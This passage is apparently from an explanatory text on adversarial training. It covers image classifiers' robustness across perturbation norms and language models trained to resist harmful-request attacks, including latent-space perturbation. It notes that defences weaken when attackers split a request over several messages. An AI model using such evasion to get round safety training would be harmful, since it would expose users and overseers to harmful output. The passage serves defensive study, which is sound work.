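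The resulting robustness extended to some other attacks. Their largest network was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, but it beat earlier networks trained in the same way by about 14 points under an ℓ2 attack and 13 under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. These attacks still made only small changes to ImageNet photographs, so the results do not establish how a model would behave when answering questions about an image or following instructions written in it. Training on vast amounts of data without attacks is not enough to make a model robust, since Salvatore and colleagues note that the standard CLIP model remains vulnerable.

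Error is harder to define for a language model that answers requests. An attacker who wants a harmful answer can rewrite the whole request, so there is no natural equivalent of a pixel budget, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Adversarial training usually minimises the cross-entropy of a safe reply to an attacked request, sometimes with a second term that makes a harmful reply less likely. Both terms depend on the wording of particular replies, but the goal is to control the model's behaviour across all phrasings of a reply.

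The search is harder too, because text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot change a word by a small step along a gradient. Some methods therefore perturb the model's internal representations during training instead. This makes the search faster, but a perturbed representation may not correspond to any text a person could type. In tests, adversarial training has often made models more resistant to attacks similar to those used in training. The gains have been less reliable when attackers changed their approach, for instance by spreading a request over several messages.
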